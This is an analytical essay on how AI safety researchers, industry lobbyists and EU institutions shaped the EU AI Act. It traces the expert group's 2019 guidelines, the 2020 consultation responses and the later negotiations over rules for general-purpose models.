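Suppose a law sorts AI systems by the job their makers intend them to do, such as screening applicants or controlling a machine. Then somebody releases a system that can do almost any job. If path dependence is strong, lawmakers will try to fit the new system into the old categories, perhaps with an extra clause, and the people who wrote those categories will have shaped how the law treats a technology they had never seen. If the new system is a big enough shock, lawmakers will reopen the categories, and the people with the most influence will be those who have a workable text ready by then.

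A mixture is also possible, and probably more common than either pure case. Lawmakers in a hurry can add a new chapter to an old law faster than they can rewrite it. Early participants would then keep most of what they had won, while latecomers would write the chapter on the new technology. In the EU the shock came unusually early, because chatbots became a mass-market product while the AI Act was still under negotiation. That made change easier than it would have been ten years after the law passed, so the Act is a fairly weak test of path dependence.

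The sudden-change view partly supports people who held back. If shocks decide policy, Flynn's 2017 plan to prepare first and act later was sensible. But the plan requires people who know the officials and have proposals ready before the shock comes. Berkhout and Hanegraaff's finding is also a problem for the plan, because business lobbyists arrive in large numbers when everyone starts paying attention to a subject.

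A small group may not have to wait for a disaster. Crepaz and colleagues distinguish events that nobody promotes, such as the spread of a virus, from promoted ones, including successful information campaigns. FLI's open letter of March 2023 was an attempt at the second kind.

### A small group with no direct stake

In 2018 the safety community had few people working on policy and no business that a new law would damage. Judging by the pandemic evidence, such a group would probably start late or not at all, and would think it had achieved little. It would also gain less from an early start than a large firm with money at risk would.

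Nicolas estimates that the whole effective altruism movement had only about five people working on EU AI governance in early 2022. In the pandemic survey, five public-affairs staff were enough to put a single organisation in the best-staffed category.

The claim that the community had no stake is more debatable, since safety researchers could reply that human extinction would affect everybody. But the survey asked organisations how affected they were compared with other stakeholders in their country. By that reasoning, they would all have to answer "equally affected", which gives nobody a special claim on an official's time.

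Crepaz and colleagues argue that officials seek out affected groups because these groups have information that helps to solve the problem. A hotel association, for example, could tell a ministry how many of its members were about to go bankrupt. A safety organisation in 2018 had no comparable figures, since the harm it feared had not happened. It did have technical knowledge that most officials lacked and, according to Moës, wanted. That expertise might have made up for its lack of a direct stake. The survey is weak evidence on this point, because research institutes, think tanks and semi-public bodies, the respondents most like the safety community, made up only 3.3% of the 2020 sample, and the researchers divided them between the business and NGO categories.

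Staff numbers may also matter less than the table suggests. Crepaz and colleagues' review of earlier research reports that Baumgartner and others found mostly no significant link in the US between resources and getting the desired policy. Klüver found no link between a single group's resources and its success in the EU, but the combined resources of everyone on the same side did predict success. A handful of safety advocates could therefore have done well by asking for something that larger organisations also wanted, such as reliability testing, and badly by asking alone for limits on AGI. This favours taking part without mentioning catastrophe, although allies would then have had a say in what the request became.

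Research on lobbying offers an explanation for the community's silence. Established groups may stay out of an issue because they lack resources, because they expect somebody else to speak for them, or because the issue is divisive and could hurt their reputation or split their members. Karnofsky had the last of these concerns in 2016, when he worried that talk of catastrophe would turn AI researchers against safety work. It can be rational for an organisation to stay out for such a reason, even if it loses influence over the law.

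Evidence from the pandemic applies only partly to AI policy. Governments in 2020 needed help urgently, and *The Unequal Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Political Interest Representation* (Eady and Rasmussen, 2022) describes them as actively reaching out to interest groups for their expertise. No emergency forced officials to ask about AI in 2018, so a group that arrived early might have found no officials with a decision to make. The advantage of arriving first would then be smaller than in the pandemic.

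Another difference, the number of competing groups, works in the opposite direction. In March 2020 almost every organisation in Europe had something to say about the virus, so an early group had perhaps a week before the others joined in. Berkhout and Hanegraaff point out that most policy issues attract only a couple of interest groups. When so few are involved, one well-prepared person can provide much of what an official hears about the subject. AI always attracted more interest than that, because industry was interested from the start, but the field was much less crowded in 2018 than it later became. For a group too small to compete with many others, this is probably the best argument for arriving early.

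Staying involved in the debate would have taken more work than joining it early. The pandemic survey's questions about when groups started lobbying covered only three months, whereas the EU took six years to get from its AI strategy in April 2018 to final approval of the AI Act in May 2024. Anyone who had put a good sentence into an early document would have had to defend it through every later draft. A trade association with five lobbyists can assign one to do that, but an organisation with one part-time policy person would have struggled to unless it had persuaded a larger ally to care about the same sentence.

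## Who set the terms in Brussels before 2021, and were safety researchers absent?

Safety researchers were present in Brussels before 2021, but there were very few of them and they mostly lost. The EU's draft guidelines on AI ethics included a short passage on long-term risk in December 2018, but by April 2019 only a footnote was left. In June 2020 safety researchers warned the European Commission in writing about AI systems with general capabilities, but the law it proposed ten months later had no rules for such systems.

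### A hearing in Parliament

The European Parliament heard arguments about whether AI could threaten humanity before the Commission had published an AI strategy. On 19 October 2017 its science and technology panel, STOA, held a workshop that opened with a lecture by Steven Pinker of Harvard on why life was likely to keep improving. The computer scientist Peter Bentley, the statistician Olle Häggström, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, and the Oxford policy researcher Miles Brundage then debated whether it was rational to be optimistic about AI (STOA, 2018).

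Bentley argued that AI would never have the general intelligence needed to pose a serious threat, as STOA (2017) reported, while Brundage wanted people to think hard about how to shape its development. The four then wrote essays for the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018). In a panel debate summarised by the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge, Metzinger asked governments to distinguish between timescales, saying that a superhuman intelligence by 2070 was much less certain than a jump in unemployment around 2030. Metzinger also called for a Europe-wide ban on research into artificial consciousness.

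People had raised AGI in Parliament more than two years before Moës said, in 2020, that it was too early to raise it in Brussels, but they had not persuaded many officials that it was urgent. In *Why artificial intelligence matters*, a March 2019 briefing for members of the same Parliament, Boucher (2019) contrasted AI that helps to diagnose cancer with self-replicating robots, which he called "a speculated and unlikely future".

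### The 52 experts

The Commission took outside advice from its High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members it appointed in June 2018. It asked them for ethics guidelines, then policy and investment recommendations. Köszegi, a member, describes an open selection process that spring. Safety organisations could therefore have put people forward, though it is unclear how many did.

Industry had half the seats in the group. Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed members for their article *No red lines*, counted 23 people from companies such as Google, Nokia, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including trade associations. They found only four ethics experts, and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told them that the software company SAP in effect had three seats, through its own AI expert, the trade body DIGITALEUROPE, and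 the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection.

The safety community had at least one seat, held by Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Metzinger, who represented Europe's universities, was an ally on long-term risk, although he was especially worried that people might build machines able to suffer.

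The group's staff had a Cambridge connection too. Charlotte Stix, a former policy officer at the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, was its coordinator for a time, according to her INFORMATIK 2021 conference biography, *Charlotte Stix*. Before Cambridge she had worked in the Commission's robotics and AI unit, where, DigiChina reports, she contributed to the EU's AI strategy. But someone else was coordinator when the group published its draft guidelines, and a coordinator does not decide what the experts conclude.

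Two sympathetic members out of 52 could put a subject on the table. To keep it in the text they needed allies.

### The passage on long-term risk

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, listed five "critical concerns". Four were about identifying people without their consent, AI that poses as a human, the scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons. The fifth was headed "Potential longer-term concerns", and the group warned that this part had been "highly controversial" among its members, who had not agreed on it.

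The passage conceded that all current AI was limited to particular domains and that long-term scenarios were speculative. It argued that it still made sense to keep these scenarios in mind and to spend resources on reducing the uncertainty, because the damage could be very high even if the probability was very low. Its examples were AI with subjective experience, AI that forms moral judgements and acts on them, and AGI that improves itself without supervision.

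A footnote on self-improving AGI described a risk close to the safety community's central fear. Such a system might "lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nobody could guarantee that its goals would stay the same while it built more powerful successors.

The passage would not have limited any developer, and the guidelines were voluntary anyway. If it had survived, it would have been useful mainly as a precedent, an official European text that later drafters could cite or copy.

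It was also a poor way to raise worries about control. Artificial consciousness came first in the list, and its footnotes discussed the suffering and possible rights of machines. A reader who found that far-fetched could easily have dismissed the rest of the list too.

The safety community also influenced the draft in another way. A footnote lists six earlier sets of AI principles, starting with the Asilomar AI Principles, drawn up under FLI's auspices in 2017. This influence is easy to miss because the expert group's own five principles (do good, do no harm, preserve human autonomy, be fair, be transparent) contain nothing specific to very capable AI.

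The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the group presented the final version on 8 April 2019. This version no longer had a section on long-term concerns. Klöver and Fanta found what was left of that section in a footnote, which recorded that some members saw superintelligence, artificial consciousness and similar developments as possible long-term risks, and that many others thought this unrealistic.

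### Why did it disappear?

According to Klöver and Fanta, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. Dignum is a professor of responsible AI and Floridi was then a professor of philosophy at Oxford; neither was an industry representative. The article quotes Metzinger at length and includes no reply from Dignum or Floridi, so it is best read as the losing side's account.

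Metzinger has consistently objected to what was lost, but he has blamed different people for it. In an April 2019 newspaper article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he complained that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks" but still called them the best in the world. In July 2021 he told the German university magazine Forschung & Lehre, in *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), that business representatives above all had stifled more serious ethical proposals. In *Applied ethics* (2025), he blamed both "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" for the dismissal of artificial consciousness, the account that best fits the reported threats.

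Häggström, working from outside the group, commented publicly on the draft guidelines in January 2019 and wrote some text for them with Metzinger towards the end of the group's work. The day after the guidelines were published, Häggström (2019) reported in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that none of this text made the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted him as saying that the real substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed".

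Floridi and Dignum do not seem to have publicly explained the reported threat to resign. In *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* (May 2019), Floridi defended the guidelines against critics, citing Metzinger's article as one example. He replied to complaints that the guidelines were vague and had no legal force, but did not mention the deleted passage. In RISE's undated interview *The AI agenda*, Dignum said that what mattered was ethical and lawful use and good results for people and the environment. That fits a focus on existing systems but hardly explains the threat.

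Floridi's general reasons are much clearer. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) argued that a superintelligent machine is logically possible, but that nothing in computer science makes it plausible. He also argued that trends do not continue forever, citing a joke in *The Economist* that turkeys, at their current rate of growth, would dwarf the planet within 6,000 years. He called worrying about such a machine "irresponsibly distracting" because it drew attention away from climate change and from the 2.2 billion people without safely managed drinking water.

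Floridi answered the argument from expected harm directly. He thought that people who prepare for superintelligence just to be safe should, by the same logic, carry a wooden stake in case they meet a vampire. The disagreement was therefore about whether the probability of AGI was small but real, or too small to bother with. If Floridi was right that it was too small, the passage deserved to be removed. Progress in AI since 2022 has made the vampire comparison look poor. His point about distraction was weaker from the start, at least as applied here, because one subsection of a long document would not have distracted many people from problems such as drinking water.

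Floridi disclosed that Google had funded some of his research, and Google was also a member of the expert group. But that is weak evidence that he was speaking for industry, since he has argued against fears of superintelligence at length and with obvious relish.

The episode supports the claim about absence, but in an odd way. Ethics scholars prevailed over people worried about long-term risk, but those people were present and had got their text into the draft. More safety researchers might have saved the passage, since a few of them could also have threatened to leave, but that might equally have led to deadlock and the same footnote. In a group that wants every member to sign, it is easier to keep something out than to get it in, and the safety side was trying to add something.

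### The red lines

Another dispute in the same group ended similarly in 2019, but what happened afterwards was different. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, they proposed limits on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI that hides what it is.

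Here the opposition did come from industry. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives pressed to remove the phrase "red lines" from the whole document, and the word "non-negotiable" disappeared too. Pachl singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, who declined to comment. The final guidelines referred instead to concerns and tensions that people would have to weigh against each other.

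Yet three of the four subjects returned in the Commission's draft law of April 2021. It banned social scoring by public authorities, restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places, and required chatbots to disclose that they were machines. The draft left out only autonomous weapons, because it exempted military AI. In Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger called this exemption a success for the arms lobby, but also said that some members of the expert group had wanted to leave the matter to national governments.

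So a defeat in the expert group was not final. Civil-liberties groups had continued to campaign, and EDRi's joint letter of January 2021 called for "red lines". The letter's influence on the draft is hard to prove, since the draft must have been well advanced by then. But the groups had been asking for bans on particular practices, which lawyers can draft as legal provisions. The people who lost the passage on long-term risk had no comparable coalition, and their request for more attention and research would have been hard to turn into an article of law.

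### The group's other document

The guidelines got most of the publicity, but the group's second document probably did more to shape the law. Pachl, a consumer advocate, and Bonefeld-Dahl, a technology lobbyist, were jointly responsible for drafting the document's proposals on regulation, the part closest to legislation. They disagreed about how much law Europe needed, and Klöver and Fanta report that the early talks were heated. The group had suspended this work in November 2018 because it feared finishing the ethics guidelines late.

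The group issued 33 recommendations in June 2019. Agence Europe summarised its position as risk-based governance of AI and a thorough mapping of the European laws that already applied. Under a risk-based approach, lawmakers put the strictest duties on the most dangerous uses and leave most others alone. Consumer groups could accept this because the worst cases would face binding rules, and industry could accept it because everything else would face few. Neither had much reason to ask how the rules would apply to an AI system with no particular use.

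The Commission might well have chosen a risk-based law without these two people, so it would be too simple to say that they set the terms. But this was probably the best time to ask how such a law would deal with general systems, and safety researchers didn't put that question in writing until a year later.

### The White Paper

The Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020, proposed binding requirements for "high-risk" AI and a two-part test for deciding what counted. The system had to be used in a sector where significant risks could be expected, such as health care, and in a way that was likely to cause them. A hospital's appointment-booking software would meet the first condition but not the second. A few uses, including recruitment and remote biometric identification, counted as high-risk in any sector.

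Members of the expert group learned about the paper from the press. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had neither waited for their final results nor sent them a copy. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". The whole group had also adopted a proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university, but the Commission had ignored it, so even a specific request could fail.

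They were just as critical of the two-part test. They argued that software moves between sectors and levels of risk change over time, so anything the Commission had not clearly labelled high-risk could enter Europe looking harmless and later do damage in a field nobody had expected. Neither of them belonged to the safety community, but their objection would also have applied to a general-purpose system.

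Companies mostly thought the paper went too far. Science|Business' *EU struggles to go from talk to action on artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that Google criticised several of the measures, and that Microsoft asked the EU to rely on existing law as much as possible but accepted mandatory transparency for high-risk uses. The same article quotes Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who saw "an incredible opportunity" to deal with high-risk applications and set standards for the world. Belfield's examples of risk were threats to life and liberty from new applications, and a reader could have inferred only from the centre's name that Belfield worked on human extinction.

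Blunter arguments came only from people without standing in Brussels. In April 2020 a blogger writing as samsarana objected that the Commission had named risks to fundamental rights and physical safety as the main ones without checking whether they were. The blogger suggested surveying experts on the likelihood and severity of various risks, and warned that the leading powers might need to agree to slow progress in AI capabilities while safety work caught up. The Commission was trying to increase European investment in AI and would not have wanted to hear this.

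### Two warnings in June 2020

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, responded to the White Paper in June 2020. Its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) supported the risk-based approach and called the two criteria reasonable, but pointed out two gaps in them.

One was about probability. The Commission wanted to know whether significant risks were likely, but catastrophes usually are not. An AI failure in a nuclear power plant might never be "expected to occur" but would still be worth preventing. The centre proposed the ordinary definition of risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and cited a 2015 EU document that already used it.

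The other was about generality. The test worked for a narrow application in a single sector, but some systems had "general capabilities that extend across sectors". The centre warned that these "might evade regulatory scrutiny" while posing greater risks than a narrow product. A footnote gave three signs that AI was becoming more general, including GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had announced weeks before.

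This was a very good forecast but a modest request. The centre conceded in the same footnote that such systems were not necessarily common yet, and it asked the Commission only to "clarify" how it would assess them. An official who agreed would still have had to decide who should carry the duties, what they should be, and which models they should cover. Superintelligence comes up in another footnote, which cites the paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn only to support the point that rules should leave room for future developments.

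The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020), dated 14 June, asked the Commission to consider AI "not just as it is now" but in the forms it was likely to take, because future systems would be more capable and more general, and laws can long outlast their intended lifespan. More than 100 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers in the world, as well as Tallinn, Häggström, Moës, Belfield and other staff of the Cambridge and Oxford centres.

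The letter shows that the safety community could gather prominent signatories for a European consultation in 2020. It proposed no rule, so a Commission official could have agreed with every sentence without changing anything. It also didn't mention extinction or loss of control, which may be why so many computer science professors were willing to sign it.

### The draft law of April 2021

On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. It dropped the test by sector but continued to sort AI systems by what people would use them for. The draft had four tiers:

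- **Banned uses**, such as social scoring by public authorities.
- **High-risk systems**, which were either safety components of products such as medical devices, or systems for listed purposes such as sorting job applications, marking exams, assessing credit and controlling borders.
- **Uses with a duty of disclosure**, such as chatbots and deepfakes.
- **Everything else**, which had no new obligations, though companies could sign up to voluntary codes.

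Most of the law concerned high-risk systems. Providers would have to manage risks throughout a system's life, use suitable data, produce technical documentation, record events automatically, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The Commission traced these requirements to the expert group's ethics guidelines.

This partly tests Moës's prediction that safety wording, once included, would be copied into later documents. "Technical robustness and safety" and human oversight were two of the seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines, and robustness and human oversight both became legal duties in the 2021 draft. The guidelines also required that AI benefit everyone, "including future generations", but that did not become a binding duty. So the prediction was fairly accurate for terms that engineers already knew how to use. But people could support robustness without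 worrying about AGI, so the safety community can't claim much of the credit for it.

The draft had no rules for general-purpose AI. The rules that applied to a system depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider had in mind. Suppose a company offered a large language model for any purpose, and a small firm used it to build a tool for sorting job applications. The small firm would have been the provider of a high-risk system and would have had to document the system's data and prove its robustness, although it had never seen the data used to train the model. The company that trained the model would have had no duties. GovAI had worried about roughly this gap, and later negotiators filled it.

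The table compares requests in the Centre for the Governance of AI's submission with the draft.

| Request in June 2020 | Draft of April 2021 |
|---|---|
| Define risk by both likelihood and severity | Yes, in the test for adding uses to the high-risk list |
| Take account of how widely people use a system | Yes, as a factor in the same test |
| Review the rules regularly | Yes |
| Make systems robust when they interact with other systems | Partly, through a general duty of resilience |
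| Set up a database of AI incidents | Partly: providers report serious incidents to the authorities |
| Have independent bodies check high-risk systems before sale | Mostly no: for most listed uses, providers check their own |
| Cover harm to public interests as well as to individuals | No: the test covers health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Make clear how the rules apply to general systems | No |

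The safety community did not do badly by this list, but the matches don't prove that it had influence. The definition of risk was already standard in the EU, as the centre itself had shown, and the Commission reviews most of its laws. Many other people could have made the requests that did well. The most distinctive request, to deal with general systems, failed.

### Too few people, or too little to ask for?

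Small numbers are one plausible explanation for the failure. Safety researchers had one member in a 52-person group, two texts in a public consultation and a few academics interested in Brussels, while companies had 26 seats. People who wanted general systems covered could also have followed up with officials between June 2020 and April 2021, when the Commission was writing the law, which might have kept their submissions from being forgotten.

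But more safety researchers would not have been enough. Those who did take part supported the structure that later caused the trouble, and they had no alternative clause to offer. Ten more people giving the same advice would probably have led to the same draft, perhaps with a sentence in the preamble about future developments. To change it further, someone would have had to write a workable rule for general-purpose models in 2020, when the best example was a few weeks old and hardly any business depended on it. The community's earlier decision to put off concrete proposals hurt its influence here. Even a good clause could have failed, since the Commission would have had to regulate a product that most of its officials had never seen.

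Early involvement did give some people standing with the EU. The EU later appointed 60 experts to the AI Act's scientific panel, which advises on the risks of general-purpose models. According to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, they include Stix, the expert group's former coordinator, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo, who both signed the open letter of June 2020.

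## How did rules for general-purpose AI enter the EU AI Act after the draft was published?

Rules for general-purpose AI entered the AI Act in two stages, one before ChatGPT and one after. In 2022, EU governments agreed that companies making general-purpose systems should have duties of their own. In 2023, negotiators added stricter duties for the most capable models, and these were much closer to what the safety community wanted.

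Once the Commission has proposed a law, the Council of the EU and the European Parliament amend it separately. The Council represents the national governments, which take six-month turns chairing it and drafting its compromises. The Parliament is directly elected. Negotiators from all three institutions then meet in closed talks called trilogues to agree on a single text.

### Slovenia's exemption

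Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, was the first to write general-purpose AI into the text, and did so to exempt it. Under its new Article 52a, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself have brought a company under the Act. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the matching passage of the preamble, under which such a system "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Whoever gave the system a purpose would have counted as the provider and carried all the duties.

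Slovenia justified its article in a progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), on the grounds that the maker of a general-purpose system might have little or no influence over whether someone else's finished product complied. This is true, but a small firm building on the system has just as little influence over how its maker trained it. Slovenia's article would have turned the gap that the Centre for the Governance of AI had pointed out in June 2020 into official policy.

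It is unclear who put the subject on the agenda. Slovenia said its draft was based on discussions among the governments and written comments from 18 of them. Officials could have read FLI's position paper, published that August, but companies also had good reason to want the question settled and to prefer Slovenia's approach.

### France's reversal

France took over the chair in January 2022. On 13 May it proposed deleting Slovenia's article and adding a part to the law, Title IA, with duties for the makers of general-purpose systems. The proposal, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), presents the change as a fairer division of responsibility between these makers and the companies that build high-risk products on their systems.

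The Commission's rules for high-risk systems all referred to a system's "intended purpose", which a general-purpose system doesn't have. France kept those rules and added a sentence interpreting "intended purpose" as possible use in a high-risk system. A language model that could sort job applications would therefore have come under the rules even if its maker had never suggested that use.

Makers would have had to manage risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation and instructions, and make their systems accurate, robust and secure. They would also have had to give firms building on their systems the information those firms needed to comply. France left out two of the high-risk requirements, human oversight and automatic record-keeping. Makers would have been allowed to check their own compliance.

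The new title had two large exceptions. It exempted small and medium-sized companies. It also exempted any company that in good faith ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions and had no good reason to expect misuse.

Governments moved from a full exemption for general-purpose AI to substantial duties in less than six months. This partly fits the idea of path dependence, since France made the change by reinterpreting a phrase and left the Commission's categories alone. But Slovenia's wording, which might have seemed "sticky" in December 2021, did not last until May 2022.

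### The Council's position of 2022

The Czech Republic chaired the Council next and went through several more drafts. On 18 November 2022 the governments' ambassadors unanimously approved the resulting text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Ministers adopted the text as the Council's position on 6 December, as the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022) records.

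The ambassadors settled the text of the Council's proposal 12 days before ChatGPT launched, so the launch did not shape it. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, places the proposal "just after the launch of ChatGPT", which is when the ministers voted on it.

The Czech version was stricter than the French one on paper, because it applied all the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, to general-purpose systems. But it was weaker in practice, because those requirements would take effect only after the Commission passed a further legal act adapting them. The Commission would have up to 18 months from the law's entry into force to do so. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so that deadline would have fallen in February 2026. The Council of the EU said this procedure would let governments "keep the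 final say" over how the requirements applied. According to Agence Europe, earlier Czech drafts already contained the provision. The Czech version also kept the exception for companies that ruled out high-risk uses.

By the time ChatGPT appeared, governments had accepted a definition of general-purpose AI and the principle that its makers should have duties, but not the idea that a very capable model might be dangerous in itself. A company's duties depended on whether customers might use its system for one of the listed purposes, such as marking exams or assessing credit. A company whose model could help somebody make a biological weapon would have had no extra duties for that reason.

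### Who wanted these rules, and who didn't?

Microsoft told the Czech presidency in an open letter that the law did not need a separate section on general-purpose AI, as Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* reports. Shortly before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI also argued to the EU that the rules should cover applications rather than the underlying technology. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) draws on internal documents and about a dozen interviews to show that American technology companies had tried to keep general-purpose systems out of the law.

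Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in early 2023 that this lobbying had worked, because both the Council and Parliament had put off the hard decisions. The text supports only part of that conclusion. Microsoft wanted no section on general-purpose AI, but the Council adopted one. The companies did gain time and a way to avoid the rules through their own instructions for use. Arguably, they failed to prevent the regulation of general-purpose AI but did well in the debate over its form.

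At least two organisations from the safety community worked on the Act. The Future Society, which Moës represented in Brussels, joined the EU's lobby register on 11 September 2018, more than two years before the Commission published its draft. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) lists, in the entry for September 2024, four people whose work on EU policy added up to two full-time jobs, and seven high-level meetings with the Commission.

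The other was FLI, which joined the German parliament's lobby register on 31 January 2022, according to the German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). FLI may have been lobbying before then, because the register had opened only that month. It also runs a website that tracks the AI Act and publishes analyses of it, which lets a small organisation with few resources become useful to people who need to follow a long negotiation. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* describes working closely with leading AI developers on its policy positions, so safety advocates and companies were not simply on opposing sides.

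Nobody can compare the two sides' spending directly, because the EU stopped requiring non-commercial organisations to declare a lobbying budget in September 2021. But the difference must be very large. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on lobbying over EU technology rules in 2025, whereas The Future Society had the equivalent of two people.

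A lack of money does not fully explain why the safety side was so small, since Open Philanthropy had plenty. After the final deal, critics argued that the funder had been too wary of advocacy and lobbying. One of its staff replied that it had needed time to build the capacity to understand such opportunities and start funding them. This explanation is more ordinary than the fear of premature rules or the "sign uncertainty" that its staff had described earlier. Open Philanthropy may have had too few people to judge grant applications from advocates, even after it had become more willing to fund them. The same staff member doubted that money for policy research and work in Brussels should have gone to public campaigns instead.

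These facts do not prove that FLI or The Future Society caused the French reversal. Governments had their own reason to want it, since European firms were likely to build products on American models and would have been held responsible for them. An advocate who made that point to a ministry would have been appealing to an interest the government already had, which had a much better chance of success than a request about superintelligence. This fits research on lobbying that finds a group's success depends on everyone on the same side of the issue.

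### Parliament and ChatGPT

Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, but ChatGPT made the debate much more urgent. The chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes legislators as surprised by its popularity.

In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members leading Parliament's work on the law, proposed classifying AI systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, replied that this would make many activities high-risk "that are not risky at all". His objection was reasonable, since the rule would have treated a chatbot writing a birthday poem much like software that decides who gets a loan.

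Lobbyists noticed the proposal immediately. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 67 meetings on AI between members and outside groups that month, more than in any other month that year. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each had four, and the American Chamber of Commerce had seven. Members had registered 277 such meetings in 2023 by mid-October, 185 of them with companies or trade associations and about one in ten with civil society. Industry had a larger share of meetings with senior Commission officials, who held 84 of their 97 meetings on AI with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

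These counts measure access, and a company can have many meetings and still not get the rules it wants. But they give some reason to doubt any account in which a few safety advocates simply out-argued the industry.

Parliament dropped the idea of treating general-purpose AI systems as high-risk and adopted a narrower approach. On 14 June 2023 it voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text with a new Article 28b on "foundation models". According to Inside Privacy, the text defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Parliament had largely taken this definition from a paper by researchers at Stanford University.

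Article 28b would have required makers of foundation models to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, makers of generative models, which produce text or images, would also have had to disclose that AI had made the content, guard against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted training data.

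Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change from the March proposal to lobbying. EDRi's Sarah Chander thought the final version covered much less than Parliament's earlier work on general-purpose systems. For the safety community, however, Article 28b was probably an improvement on the Council's position. It gave model makers duties whether or not anyone could use the model for a listed purpose, and they could not avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses in the instructions.

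Still, Parliament's article was only partly about safety as AI safety researchers use the term. Its parts on the environment, copyright and democracy were closer to the concerns of ethics and accountability groups, publishers and artists. The Council of the EU also justified the rules in terms of fairness rather than catastrophe. Its negotiating note from late 2023 describes both Parliament's article and its own as ways to share responsibility more fairly among companies in the supply chain.

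Parliament's text also copied safety wording from an earlier document, as Moës had predicted lawmakers would. It set out six general principles for all AI systems, including "technical robustness and safety", and all six came from the seven requirements in the 2019 ethics guidelines. The wording survived four years of drafting, but the final law mentions the guidelines' principles only in its preamble, where they are not legally binding.

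Parliament also loosened the law's dependence on intended purpose in the testing rules. The Commission's draft required companies to test high-risk systems against measures suited to their intended purpose. Parliament's amendments (European Parliament, *Texts adopted*, 2023) added "reasonably foreseeable misuse" alongside intended purpose, and deleted a line under which tests need not go beyond what that purpose required.

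### The revolt of autumn 2023

By October the negotiators were discussing several levels of duty for foundation models. The top level would cover "very capable" models with abilities beyond the state of the art that people might not yet fully understand. Their makers might have had to accept regular outside testing and independent audits. The Future Society estimated that about ten companies would fall into this category. Four and a half years earlier, a speculative sentence about such systems had been too controversial for the main text of a voluntary ethics document.

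The companies disagreed about how to respond. In a paper dated 13 October, days before the press reported the plan, Microsoft advised governments to regulate only the most capable models. Google asked the negotiators to reject the top level, comparing the approach to regulating how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the car. Two people at The Future Society could not have matched the 134 pages of suggested rewording that Meta had sent governments, which were laid out in the same four columns as the negotiators' working document.

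The most serious opposition came from European governments. German, French and Italian officials met technology companies in October, and the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, afterwards called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI", according to Social Europe. In November the three governments opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) mainly blames American companies but also describes the role of Mistral, a French start-up.

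Mistral's experience counts against the theory that early participants have the advantage. The company was founded in May 2023, two years after the Commission published its draft, and had about 18 employees that autumn. It opened a Brussels lobbying office in the summer, and by November the French government was arguing its case. Germany had a similar interest in its own start-up, Aleph Alpha. Each company offered its government the hope of a national champion in AI, so neither needed years of work in expert groups.

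But Mistral's lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs, and President Macron reportedly listened to him. O already had the authority that Moës thought latecomers would lack. Mistral joined the debate late but hired someone who was already established in policy. The safety community could also have tried this shortcut with a former minister or senior official.

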